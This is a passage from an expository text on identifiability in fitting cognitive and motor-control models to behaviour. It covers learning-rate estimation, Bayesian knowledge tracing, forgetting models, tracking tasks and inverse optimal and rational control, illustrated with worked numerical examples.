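The first two learners have the same product $\alpha\beta$, so they behave identically after one reward. After many rewards, choices depend only on $\beta$, so the first and third learners behave identically. The observer therefore needs late trials to find $\beta$, and early trials to find $\alpha$ once $\beta$ is known. On average, one late choice provides at least as much evidence for telling the first two learners apart as 17 choices made after two rewards.

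A learner has only one set of early trials with each pair of machines. If the payouts never change, a session of a thousand plays may determine $\beta$ well but constrain $\alpha$ only weakly. New machines would provide more early trials. An unexpected miss would also help, because it makes the values change again and supplies the excitation that steady payouts lack. Wilson and Collins also suggest rewriting a model whose parameters trade off. Here the observer could estimate $\alpha\beta$ and $\beta$ instead of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because early choices determine the product directly.

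Some researchers fix one of the two parameters. Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues (2022), in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, had 60 people learn by trial and error to press a key for six of twelve pictures and not to press it for the other six. A press always won money for the first six and always lost it for the others. With such predictable feedback, the learning rate and the randomness of choice are strongly correlated, so they set the learning rate, $\alpha$, to 0.06 for everyone. They wanted to know why people told the pictures apart better in blocks without feedback. In the best-fitting model, removing feedback made people less inclined to press at all but didn't change their sensitivity to what they had learned. The pattern was the same for a wide range of other values of $\alpha$, so this conclusion didn't depend on the value they chose. However,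 a model with $\alpha$ fixed can't be used to estimate how fast these people learn.

Choices alone can't determine $\beta$, however many trials there are. If a payout of 1 is worth $\gamma$ to the learner, its learned values scale with $\gamma$, so its choices depend on $\beta$ and $\gamma$ only through their product, $\beta\gamma$. A learner with $\beta = 5$ who values a payout at 1 behaves exactly like one with $\beta = 2$ who values it at 2.5. Van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, point out that researchers usually set $\gamma$ to 1 without saying so, and that $\alpha$ remains identifiable whatever value they assume. (They say behaviour determines the ratio $\beta/\gamma$, but in this model it determines the product.) If a study finds lower values of $\beta$ in older people, they may choose more randomly,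 or they may care less about winning.

The estimates can also be wrong if the learning rate varies. *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown* simulated agents that learned faster after unexpected outcomes, then fitted a model with a fixed learning rate. The estimated learning rates were too high and the estimated inverse temperatures too low. This is probably because a single rate can't match both the large updates after a surprise and the small ones at other times, so the mismatch looks like random choice, which lowers the estimated inverse temperature. An observer could therefore mistake an agent that adapts sensibly for an erratic one.

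### What an average curve hides

Because each learner makes few early choices, researchers often average the curves of many learners. The average may have a shape that no individual curve has.

Suppose a rat never presses a lever until it discovers that pressing produces food, and then presses it on every trial. On each trial, a rat that hasn't yet made the discovery has a 10% chance of making it. After $n$ trials, the expected share of rats that press is $1 - 0.9^n$, which gives 10%, 19%, 27% and so on. The values of a learner with $\alpha = 0.1$ follow the same curve. Fitting a learning rate to the average would therefore give 0.1, although every rat learned in a single trial.

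The observer can find out which kind of learning took place by testing each rat twice in a row without feedback. After seven trials, the average press rate is 52%. If every rat presses with probability 0.52, about 27% will press on both tests. If 52% have made the discovery and the rest haven't, 52% will press on both.

William Estes warned in 1956 about drawing conclusions from group curves, and many psychologists have repeated the warning. In 2004 Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam suggested fitting each animal's curve separately with a Weibull function,

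$$1 - e^{-(n/L)^S},$$

where $L$ sets how many trials learning takes and $S$ sets its shape. With $S = 1$ the curve rises steadily from the first trial. With a large $S$ it stays near zero for a while and then jumps.

Justin Harris did this for rats that were learning to approach a food dispenser. Responses often began only after a delay, but then increased relatively gradually, so these rats didn't learn in a single jump. He also found that another model fitted each rat equally well. In it, the strength of the rat's learning grows along an ordinary exponential curve, but the rat doesn't respond until the strength passes a threshold. If the strength after $n$ trials is $1 - 0.9^n$ and the threshold is 0.5, the rat does nothing for six trials and starts to respond at the seventh, although it learned the most on the first. The delay may therefore come from how the rat expresses its learning,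 in which case a learning rate taken straight from the response curve would be wrong.

Researchers average learning curves because individual curves are noisy. Smith, Frank and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Analysis of Learning in Behavioral Experiments*, criticise the usual analyses for needing many trials from many animals to establish that learning has occurred. They instead treat learning as a process that changes over time and estimate it dynamically.

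Averaging also complicates an old question about how practice makes people faster. Two common formulas for the time a task takes after $n$ rounds of practice are

$$T_n = A + Be^{-cn} \qquad \text{and} \qquad T_n = A + Bn^{-c},$$

where $A$ is the best time the person can ever reach. On the exponential curve, each round removes the same fraction of the time still to be saved. On the power curve, that fraction shrinks as practice goes on, so learning itself slows down.

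Suppose everyone's curve is exponential, but half the people remove 50% of the remaining excess with each round and the other half remove 5%. The average excess falls by 28% in the first round but by only 5% in the eleventh, because by then the fast learners have almost nothing left to gain. The average's proportional rate of improvement therefore declines, as it does in a power curve, although nobody's learning rate changed. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that averaging had made practice curves look like power curves, and that individual curves are closer to exponential. To estimate a person's learning rate, an observer should therefore fit that person's own curve, then average the estimates if they need a group figure.

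### Knowing, guessing and slipping

Tutoring software often uses a model of learning in jumps to decide when a student has practised enough. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in the 1990s, a student either knows a skill or doesn't. The model has four parameters:

- the prior $p_0$, the probability that the student knows the skill at the start;
- the learn rate $t$, the probability that a student who doesn't know it learns it at each opportunity to practise;
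- the slip rate $s$, the probability that a student who knows it answers wrongly;
- the guess rate $g$, the probability that a student who doesn't know it answers correctly.

*Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* notes that users of the model typically assume that students never forget. The rats with the lever are a special case of the model, with prior, slip and guess rates of 0 and a learn rate of 0.1.

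After $n$ opportunities, the probability that a student doesn't know the skill is $(1-p_0)(1-t)^n$. The share of correct answers across a class is therefore

$$(1-s) - (1-s-g)(1-p_0)(1-t)^n.$$

This curve has only a ceiling, a rate of approach and a starting height, so it cannot determine all four of the model's parameters. The ceiling gives $s$ and the rate gives $t$, but $g$ and $p_0$ affect the curve only through the product $(1-s-g)(1-p_0)$. If $s = 0.1$ and $t = 0.2$, a class in which half the students start out knowing the skill and the others guess correctly 10% of the time has the same curve as one in which a fifth start out knowing it and the others guess correctly 40% of the time.

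In *Identifiability*, Beck and Chang (2007) made this point with three hypothetical sets of parameters. All three gave the same performance curve over ten opportunities but different curves for the probability of knowing the skill. In one set students rarely guessed, and in another guessing accounted for 30% of correct responses. The difference matters to a tutor. If a student in the first of our two classes answers the first question correctly, the probability that the student already knew the skill is 0.90. In the second class it is 0.36, so that student needs more practice.

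For about ten years, researchers treated this as a problem of identifiability. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (Van de Sande, 2013) worked out which sets of parameters are equivalent, and *Tracking student progress in a game-like learning* (Gweon, Lee and colleagues, 2015) still described the problem as poorly understood. *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2017) then used an existing theorem about hidden Markov models, a class that includes this model, to show that the model's parameters are identifiable under mild conditions.

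The equivalence holds for the average curve, but the software records each student's answers in order. The two classes differ in how one answer relates to the next:

| | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the skill at the start | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| First answer correct | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second answer correct | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Second correct, if the first was correct | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Second correct, if the first was wrong | 0.32 | 0.52 |

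In the first class, a correct answer usually means that the student knows the skill, so another is likely to follow, whereas in the second class it is often a lucky guess. With enough pairs of answers, an observer could therefore tell which class they came from, just as testing each rat twice would show whether it had learned in a jump. This works only under certain conditions. For instance, if every student knows the skill at the start, no amount of data can determine the guess rate.

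Doroudi and Brunskill argue that the real difficulty is instead what they call semantic model degeneracy, in which the best-fitting parameter values are inconsistent with what the parameters are supposed to mean. They showed that this can happen by fitting the model to data from other learning processes. Suppose, for example, that students learn gradually and are getting 60% of answers right when the session ends. A model with only two states may describe them as knowing the skill with a slip rate of 0.4, when they have only half learned it. More data would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't measure how often students slip.

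Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, also warn that the usual fitting algorithm may settle on a local optimum or return degenerate parameters, and they propose limits on the parameter values. Beck and Chang's 30% was also the maximum allowed for their guess rate. Such limits rule out absurd estimates, but if the best fit lies beyond a limit, the reported value is the limit the researcher chose.

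### A model that includes forgetting

To estimate forgetting, the observer needs a model with a parameter for it. Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, propose one in which a student's mastery of each concept is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with practice and decays without it. If $k_i$ is mastery of concept $i$, then

$$\frac{dk_i}{dt} = \left[\sum_j A_{ij}\left(1 - e^{-h_j p_j}\right)\right](1 - k_i) - \Lambda_i k_i.$$

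Here $p_j$ is how intensively the student practises concept $j$. The gain $h_j$ determines how quickly extra practice stops helping. The number $A_{ij}$ measures how much practice on concept $j$ improves concept $i$, so $A_{11}$ is direct learning and $A_{21}$ might be how much practising fractions helps with percentages. The factor $1 - k_i$ slows learning as mastery approaches 1, and $\Lambda_i$ is the rate of forgetting.

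For two concepts, all eight parameters are provably structurally identifiable if the practice schedule includes an interval when the student rests from both concepts, one when they practise only the first at varying intensity, and one when they practise only the second at varying intensity. The proof gives a formula for each parameter.

The rest interval gives the forgetting rates. Without practice the equation reduces to $dk_i/dt = -\Lambda_i k_i$, so mastery decays exponentially. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in five days, then

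$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{5}\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} \approx 0.058 \text{ per day},$$

and the student would lose half of any mastery in about 12 days.

The observer then turns to the interval in which the student practises only the first concept. Suppose mastery $k$ is 0.6 and rises by 0.0135 a day when the student practises for one hour a day. Forgetting takes away $0.0575 \times 0.6 = 0.0345$ a day, so practice must be adding 0.048. Dividing by $1 - k = 0.4$ gives a learning rate of 0.12. If mastery rises from the same level by 0.0375 a day when the student practises for two hours a day, the same calculation gives 0.18.

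The ratio of the two rates is 1.5. According to the model, it should be

$$\frac{1 - e^{-2h}}{1 - e^{-h}} = 1 + e^{-h},$$

so $e^{-h} = 0.5$ and $h \approx 0.69$. It follows that $A_{11} = 0.12/0.5 = 0.24$. A single intensity wouldn't be enough, because a learning rate of 0.12 at one hour a day is equally compatible with $A_{11} = 0.15$ and $h = 1.61$. During the same interval, the student isn't practising the second concept. If mastery of it decays more slowly than $\Lambda_2$ predicts, or even rises, the difference gives $A_{21}$. Exchanging the two concepts gives the remaining parameters.

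On simulated data without noise, these formulas returned the true parameters to within rounding error. In another simulation with five concepts, fitting the model recovered exactly which concepts helped which, although the proof doesn't cover more than two concepts.

The formulas assume that the observer sees mastery itself, continuously and without error, and even small errors make the estimates much worse. Errors of 0.01 in mastery put the estimates off by 18%, errors of 0.02 by 75%, and errors of 0.05 by about 34 times the true values. In our example, the ratio of the learning rates has to lie between 1 and 2, so the formulas would have no solution if noise pushed it to 2.1. Longer rests make the estimate of the forgetting rate more accurate. If the observer overestimates the final mastery by 0.05, the estimate of $\Lambda$ is 28% too low after a five-day rest but only 16% too low after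 a twenty-day rest.

### Forgetting rates from 25,000 students

Kostanian and Beklaryan then fitted the model to Junyi, a public collection of students' answers to online exercises. They used 25,000 students and 39 topics, and measured time in answers, so the forgetting rates were per answer, not per day. The estimated forgetting rates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the difficulty of the topics, which they calculated as the error rate in the same records. Since it seems plausible that students forget hard topics faster, the correlation could be evidence that the model had measured forgetting, but it is weaker evidence than if they had calculated difficulty from separate records. They say that researchers in this field commonly accept such a correlation as a sign that a parameter is meaningful.

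They tested the result with four controls. In the first, they shuffled the order of each student's answers and refitted the model. Forgetting is a change over time, so shuffling should remove any trace of it. The correlation with difficulty was 0.829, compared with 0.845 for the same run with the answers in their original order.

The second control was ordinary Bayesian knowledge tracing. Its slip rate correlated with difficulty at 0.795 and its guess rate at −0.699, so a parameter can track difficulty about this well without measuring forgetting.

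The third control replaced the count of answers with the real time between them, and compared the estimated rates with a direct measure of how much accuracy on each topic declined after a gap. The correlation was 0.49. The fourth control repeated this comparison without the real times and found a correlation of 0.504, so including the real times did not improve the model's estimates of how much students forgot.

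Kostanian and Beklaryan ran two further tests. When they gave all 39 topics one shared forgetting rate, the model predicted answers exactly as well as before. They also simulated answers on the real schedules of all 25,000 students, but set the forgetting rates themselves. When every topic had the same true rate, the estimated rates still had a correlation of 0.72 with difficulty. When the true rates varied independently of difficulty, the estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with difficulty and only 0.18 with the true rates. The model therefore failed a parameter recovery test that used the real students' inputs. The tests don't fully explain the correlation with difficulty in the real data, which was somewhat higher than in either simulation.

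The estimates of transfer between topics were hardly better. Judged against a map of prerequisites drawn up by experts, they ranked a true link above a false one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why the forgetting rate absorbed difficulty

If a student practises steadily, mastery settles at the level where learning and forgetting cancel out. Writing $a$ for the learning rate in the square brackets of the equation, that level is

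$$k^* = \frac{a}{a + \Lambda}.$$

With $a = 0.2$, a forgetting rate of 0.05 gives a mastery of 0.8, and a rate of 0.2 gives 0.5. Raising the forgetting rate therefore makes the model predict more errors on a topic, even if the student never takes a break. When students do badly on a topic for any reason, raising $\Lambda$ can account for it in the fit.

The model also has a parameter for difficulty itself. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

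$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-[b(k - 1/2) - \delta]}},$$

where $\delta$ is the difficulty of the topic and $b$ is how strongly answers depend on mastery. In the fit to Junyi, $b$ was about 1.4. With $\delta = 0$, lowering mastery from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the share of correct answers from 60% to 50%. Leaving mastery at 0.8 and raising $\delta$ to 0.42 has exactly the same effect. Once mastery has settled, the data can't show whether students forget a topic quickly or find it hard. Kostanian and Beklaryan report that the split between the two then depends on where the fitting starts and on any penalties it includes. In their fit, $\delta$ took up most of the difficulty (its correlation was 0.945), and the forgetting rates took up some of it as well.

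Breaks could help separate forgetting from difficulty, because only forgetting lowers mastery during a break. Within topics in the Junyi data, students answered 75.1% of questions correctly after gaps of less than an hour and 58.9% after gaps of more than thirty days. Forgetting may not explain the whole drop, since students who return after a month may differ from those who return within the hour. But only 2.4% of answers came after a gap of a day or more. The likelihood adds up the evidence from all the answers, so the fit mostly reflects those given after shorter gaps, which provide much evidence about difficulty but almost none about forgetting.

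The theorem shows that a certain schedule is sufficient to determine the parameters if the observer can see mastery directly. It doesn't show that every other schedule must fail, and it doesn't cover right and wrong answers, so it didn't predict this failure. Kostanian and Beklaryan likewise describe the failure only as consistent with their analysis. The evidence for the failure comes from the controls and the simulations on the real schedule.

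They recommend that teachers who want to measure forgetting schedule real rests, vary the intensity of practice at least twofold, and include some tests when mastery is not close to 0 or 1. Their simulations suggest that this may not be enough. They simulated 5,000 students who practised one topic at a time at two intensities, with tests at the start, middle and end of each rest. With the parameter values they first planned, the answers contained almost no information about forgetting, and the estimated rates correlated at only 0.11 with the true ones.

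They then chose values that made forgetting easier to see. After adjusting for difficulty, the correlation between estimated and true rates was now 0.40, and it fell to 0.03 when they shuffled the answers. The shuffling test can therefore detect real recovery when it occurs. However, true rates between 0.01 and 0.2 were estimated at between 0.044 and 0.073, so a topic that students forget twenty times as fast as another would appear to be forgotten less than twice as fast.

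## Continuous movement: delays, noise and the agent's own model of the task

Drivers and pilots move continuously, and each movement changes what they see next, whereas the agents so far have responded once per trial. Researchers study this behaviour with tracking tasks, in which a target wanders across a screen and Amy tries to keep a cursor on it with a mouse or joystick. The observer records the paths of the target and the cursor, then tries to infer Amy's delay, the noise in her eyes and hand, how much she dislikes effort, and how she expects the target to move.

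The simplest target swings steadily from side to side. If Amy's behaviour is linear, the cursor swings at the same frequency, but by a different amount and later. The ratio of the cursor's swing to the target's is her gain at that frequency, and the lateness, measured in degrees of a full cycle, is her phase lag. Her gains and phase lags at all frequencies make up her frequency response.

Suppose Amy copies the target perfectly but 0.2 seconds late. If the target swings at 4 radians per second (a full cycle every 1.57 seconds), her phase lag is $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$ radians, or 45.8 degrees. Rich has no delay, but his cursor moves towards the target at a speed proportional to the distance left, so after the target jumps, it covers 63% of the distance in 0.257 seconds. This is a first-order lag with time constant $T = 0.257$ seconds. Its phase lag at frequency $\omega$ is $\arctan(\omega T)$,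 which for Rich is also 45.8 degrees at 4 radians per second.

| Target frequency | Amy (delay of 0.2 s) | Rich (first-order lag of 0.257 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rad/s | 45.8° | 45.8° |
| 8 rad/s | 91.7° | 64.1° |

An observer can't tell a delay from sluggishness using the phase lag at one frequency, but can by also measuring the lag at a second. Rich's swings are also smaller than the target's (70% as large at 4 rad/s), but this helps only if the observer knows how large his swings would be if the target moved slowly.

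People soon learn to anticipate a target's regular swing, and their measured delay may then almost disappear. Experimenters therefore often combine several swings of different frequencies. The target seems to move at random, but the experimenters can still measure the response at each frequency.

### Operator and machine together

In the 1960s, the American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues measured how people control different machines and found that people adapt their control to the machine. If the joystick sets the cursor's speed, Amy can push the joystick in proportion to the error. If it sets the cursor's position, she has to move the joystick gradually. If it sets the cursor's acceleration, she also has to respond to how fast the error is changing.

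In all three cases, Amy and the machine together behave in roughly the same way. If $P$ is her frequency response and $C$ is the machine's, McRuer's crossover model says that

$$P(j\omega)\,C(j\omega) \approx \frac{\omega_c}{j\omega}\,e^{-j\omega\tau},$$

where $j$ is the square root of −1. The factor $1/j\omega$ represents an integrator, which adds up its input over time, and $e^{-j\omega\tau}$ represents a delay of $\tau$ seconds. The crossover frequency $\omega_c$ is the frequency at which the combined gain is 1, and the approximation holds only near it. With $\omega_c = 4$ and $\tau = 0.2$, the cursor moves towards the target at 4 centimetres a second for every centimetre of error that was on the screen 0.2 seconds ago.

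Under this model, people respond differently to different machines, so it is risky to treat a fitted frequency response as a property of the person. Amy will look sluggish with a joystick that sets position and quick with one that sets acceleration. Suppose the experimenter makes the joystick twice as sensitive. If Amy did not adapt, the crossover frequency would rise from 4 to 8 rad/s. The integrator's 90 degrees of lag and the delay's 91.7 would then total more than 180, and her corrections would make the cursor swing more and more widely. People avoid this by pushing less. An observer who measured only Amy's pushes might conclude that she had become less responsive, when she had kept the combined response of herself and the joystick the same.

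### When errors feed back into the inputs

In a tracking task, Amy responds to the error on the screen, which depends on her earlier movements. Engineers call this a closed loop. It means the observer doesn't fully control her input.

Let $r$ be the target's position, $y$ the cursor's and $e = r - y$ the error. Amy moves the joystick by $u = Pe + n$, where $n$ is random noise from her hand, and the machine turns this into $y = Cu$. If the target stays still at zero, then $e = -Cu$, and an observer who tries to estimate $P$ by dividing $u$ by $e$ gets $-1/C$, a property of the machine, whatever Amy does.

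With a moving target, the usual estimate from $u$ and $e$ tends towards a weighted average of the right answer and this wrong one:

$$wP + (1-w)\left(-\frac{1}{C}\right), \qquad w = \frac{S_r}{S_r + |C|^2 S_n}.$$

Here $S_r$ and $S_n$ are the power of the target's movement and of Amy's noise at the given frequency. If $P = 2$, $C = 1$ and the noise has a quarter of the target's power, then $w = 0.8$ and the estimate is 1.4. This is 30% too low, and a longer session won't correct it.

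One solution is to use the target's movement, which the experimenter chose and doesn't depend on Amy's noise. The observer finds the part of $u$ that correlates with $r$ and divides it by the part of $e$ that correlates with $r$. The noise averages out of both, and the ratio approaches $P$. The target must move at the frequencies of interest, which is another excitation requirement.

### Inferring noise, effort and beliefs

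A frequency response describes how Amy follows the target but doesn't explain why she lags. Her eyesight may be poor, so she waits for more evidence before moving, or she may dislike the effort of moving. Inverse optimal control can distinguish such explanations by assuming that she does as well as her senses, her hand and her dislike of effort allow. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the approach to Kalman's 1964 work on linear systems with quadratic costs, which other researchers later adapted to complex biological movement.

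Let $x_t$ be the distance from the cursor to the target at step $t$. Amy sees $y_t$, which is $x_t$ plus sensory noise. She then moves the cursor by $u_t$ plus motor noise, while the target takes a random step of its own. She tries to minimise the long-run average of

$$x_t^2 + c\,u_t^2,$$

where $c$ is the cost of effort. If all the noise is Gaussian, the best strategy has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the distance by starting from a prediction and moving a fraction $K$ of the way towards what Amy now sees. A controller then moves the cursor by a fraction $L$ of the estimated distance. Noisier senses make $K$ smaller, and a higher cost of effort makes $L$ smaller.

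Suppose the target's steps have a variance of 1. Amy's sensory noise has a variance of 2, her hand is perfectly steady, and she doesn't mind effort, so her best strategy has $K = 0.5$ and $L = 1$. Rich has perfect eyesight, but his motor noise has a variance of 0.5 and he dislikes effort ($c = 2$), so his best strategy has $K = 1$ and $L = 0.5$. On average, each of them covers half the distance to the target at every step. Half of Amy's sensory noise enters her movements, so they vary around that average with a variance of $0.5^2 \times 2 = 0.5$, the same as Rich's. Amy and Rich are therefore observationally equivalent with this target.

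If the variance of the target's steps rises to 4, Amy should rely more on what she sees and cover 73% of the distance at each step, while Rich should still cover half. This would distinguish them only if Amy notices the change. If she still believes the variance is 1, she will keep covering half. The observer may therefore have to fit her beliefs about the target as well.

To calculate the likelihood of the movements, the observer has to average over everything Amy might have seen, as in the task with the striped patches:

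$$p(x_{1:T} \mid \theta) = \int p(x_{1:T}, y_{1:T} \mid \theta)\,dy_{1:T}.$$

A trial can last about 1,000 time steps, too many for a direct calculation. But the true distance and Amy's estimate of it together depend only on their values one step earlier and on new noise. The observer can therefore go through the record once, keeping a running estimate of Amy's estimate and calculating at each step how probable the next movement was.

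### Eyesight measured by tracking

Straub, Rothkopf and Diedrichsen (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, used this likelihood to measure how precisely people see. In the traditional method, people make hundreds of separate judgements, such as comparing the positions of two blobs shown one after the other. Tracking takes far less time, but earlier researchers had analysed it with a Kalman filter alone, and their estimates of sensory noise were much larger than those from separate judgements.

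Four models were compared. The first is the Kalman filter, whose only free parameter is sensory noise. The second adds motor noise and uncertainty about the cursor's position. The third adds a penalty for effort. The fourth, called the subjective actor, adds the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong, about how the target moves.

When fitted to data simulated from the two fullest models, the two models without a cost of effort overestimated sensory noise, the Kalman filter most of all. The full model recovered its parameters well. After two minutes of tracking, its 95% interval for sensory noise ran, on average, from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. An earlier simulation of 800 separate judgements, which would take about 20 minutes, gave a wider interval, from 0.6 to 1.6 times the true value.

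Straub and colleagues then reanalysed data from three people who had done both tasks with blobs at six levels of contrast. At the five higher levels, the Kalman filter's estimates of sensory noise averaged 3.46 times those from separate judgements, and the subjective actor's averaged 2.39 times. At the lowest level, the ratios were 5.87 and 4.40. The subjective actor also reproduced the timing of people's movements better. Its predicted correlations between target and cursor speed at different lags correlated with the real ones at 0.86, compared with 0.61 for the Kalman filter.

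A ratio of 2.39 is an improvement but still far from agreement. Straub and colleagues point out that traditional tasks often produce conflicting results too, so separate judgements don't necessarily give the true value. They suspect that at the lowest contrast, people may have given up tracking a blob they could still see, or their visual systems may have combined information over a longer time. The fitted parameters don't include a delay, so an observer using such a model has to allow for delay separately. Otherwise the observer may mistake a slow response for poor eyesight or a dislike of effort.

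The fitted beliefs are perhaps the most interesting result. Two of the three people behaved as if the target had a lasting velocity, although it moved in random steps. Someone who believes this will sometimes overshoot the target and have to come back.

### Joints, muscles and looking before moving

Most movement is nonlinear. The position of a hand, for example, depends on the sines and cosines of the joint angles. The observer also usually can't see the commands to the muscles. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Schultheis and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to such cases by replacing the nonlinear equations with linear approximations around the recorded path.

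The method was tested on four simulated tasks, with 100 sets of parameters per task and 50 recorded paths per set. It was compared with a method that assumes the agent sees everything exactly and that its actions vary randomly around the best ones. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true value.

| Task | New method | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
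| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Controlling a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

In a further test, an agent in a partly lit room had to reach a target in the dark. It could judge its position accurately only near the light, so it went to the light first and then to the target. The new method correctly inferred that the agent's eyesight got worse with distance from the light and that the agent didn't like the light itself. The comparison method has no parameter for poor eyesight, so it attributed the detour to a liking for that part of the room.

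All these agents were simulated and followed the model. Straub and colleagues expect inaccurate results when an agent's beliefs are far from Gaussian, for example when it thinks the target is in one of two places but not between them. They also warn that local maxima and ambiguous solutions become more likely as the number of parameters grows.

### Optimal for the wrong task

People who expect the blob to have a velocity may be tracking it as well as possible for a blob that has one. Inverse rational control explains seemingly poor performance in this way, by assuming that the agent is doing as well as possible in the task it thinks it faces. The neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow, one of the method's developers, defines "rational" as "optimal but for the wrong model" in *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, an interview by Cashin-Garbutt (2021).

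Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the colour of each box is an unreliable clue to whether it contains food. Walking to a box and pressing its button both carry a penalty. In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per time step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the animal believes these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Without the colour clue, the chance of food in this box after the animal empties it would pass 50% after five steps, but the animal would expect this after four. An observer could therefore learn about the animal's beliefs from how soon it tries the box again.

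From 5,000 time steps, the method recovered the animal's beliefs and costs approximately. The fitted animal expected food to appear more often and last longer than the simulated one did, and it had a higher cost of pressing the button. These errors partly cancel out. If food is worth 1, an animal that believes there is a 50% chance of food and has a pressing cost of 0.3 expects to gain 0.2, and so does one that believes the chance is 60% and has a cost of 0.4. When Wu and colleagues simulated an animal with the fitted parameters, it behaved much like the original, so matching behaviour is weak evidence that each parameter is right. They expected more data to reduce the errors.

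*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to continuous movement. In its task, a "firefly" flashes briefly on the ground in a virtual world, and the agent must steer to that spot and stop. There are no landmarks, so the agent must track its position from the apparent motion of the ground. The observer sees the agent's path and actions but not what it perceives.

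To calculate a likelihood, the observer needs to know how an optimal agent would act under each candidate set of beliefs and costs. Solving the task separately for each set would take too long, so Kwon and colleagues trained neural networks to cover all of them. One network takes the agent's current belief and a set of parameter values, and chooses an action. Another estimates how much reward that action will bring. For each practice run, they drew new parameter values, let the agent act, and used the result to improve both networks. After training, the first network acts approximately optimally for the parameter values it is given.

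The method fits an agent by sampling 50 sequences of what the agent might have perceived, adjusting the parameters to make those perceptions and the agent's actions together more probable, and repeating both steps. With 500 fireflies, the estimates closely matched the true values of simulated agents. The method depends on the networks having learned equally well for all parameter values. If the networks learned poorly in some range, the fit may avoid that range even when the agent's true parameters lie in it.

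Macaques and people have also done the firefly task, for example in *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task*. *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) presented the first use of inverse rational control on experimental data, from monkeys that steered by joystick. With real animals, the observer can only compare models by how well they predict behaviour. Straub and colleagues compared models this way in their tracking study, using recordings of a person, two monkeys and a marmoset that followed moving patterns with their eyes. The subjective actor model predicted the behaviour best. This is evidence that allowing for wrong beliefs improves the predictions, but it doesn't establish that the subjects actually held the fitted beliefs.

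People can provide a stronger check because an experimenter can tell them what to aim for. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* tests whether a subject is trying to keep an object in the right position or to keep it from moving fast. It simulates an optimal agent with each aim and looks for the resulting patterns in real movements. If people told to control position show the pattern simulated for that aim, the same pattern in a monkey is better evidence that the monkey is also trying to control position.

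### If the agent isn't optimal even for its own model

Pitkow says in Cashin-Garbutt's interview that researchers can't assume that agents behave rationally, although they often make that assumption. If an agent doesn't act rationally even given its own beliefs, its mistakes will affect the fit. Random mistakes mostly look like noise, or like a low inverse temperature if the model has one. Consistent mistakes are a more serious problem because they can look like beliefs or costs.

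Suppose George tracks the same target as Amy. The target's steps have a variance of 1, and George's sensory noise has a variance of 2. His hand is steady, and he doesn't mind effort. He ought to cover half the distance he sees at each step, but out of habit he covers only 39%. His movements scatter around their average with a variance of $0.39^2 \times 2 = 0.30$. The table shows two rational agents who would behave exactly as he does.

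| | Sensory noise variance | Cost of effort | Motor noise variance | Believed variance of target's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George, with his habit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An agent who dislikes effort | 0 | 4 | 0.30 | 1 |
| An agent with a wrong belief | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both rational explanations fit George's behaviour perfectly, so a longer session or a better search would not reveal that he is following a habit. Inferring goals from choices raises a similar problem, because an odd choice may reflect an unusual goal or a mistake.

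The three explanations predict different behaviour if the task changes. If the experimenter makes accuracy four times as valuable, the agent who dislikes effort should cover 62% of the distance at each step. If the experimenter blurs the target so that the variance of the sensory noise rises from 2 to 8, the agent with the wrong belief should cover only 22%. George will still cover 39% in both cases. The test requires each change to affect only what it is meant to affect, as with the blurred pictures in the serial and parallel models.

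Changing the noise can also show which errors an agent minds most. *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks* had people use muscle signals to track a target with a cursor, and added a skewed disturbance. Suppose a disturbance pushes the cursor 10 millimetres to the right one time in five and otherwise does nothing. Someone who minimises the average squared error should aim 2 millimetres to the left, while someone who minimises the average size of the error shouldn't adjust at all. With Gaussian noise, both would adjust by the same amount, so their aim wouldn't show which cost they were minimising.

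A cost is also more believable if one value explains behaviour in many conditions. *Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025) describes an experiment in which people watched two places for a brief event. With practice, people got better when the events were short but slightly worse when they were long, which looks irrational. A model with a cost for each shift of gaze explained both results. People behaved as if avoiding one shift was worth a 1.55% chance of detecting the event, and this cost was stable across conditions and participants. The model then predicted, without any further free parameters, how people's gaze changed with practice.

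The model can also include the agent's limits. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes models in which getting information has a cost, so an agent may rationally ignore some of it. The observer infers this cost together with the agent's rewards. Such a model can explain some behaviour that would otherwise look irrational, but it also adds another parameter that the observer could wrongly adjust to fit consistent mistakes.

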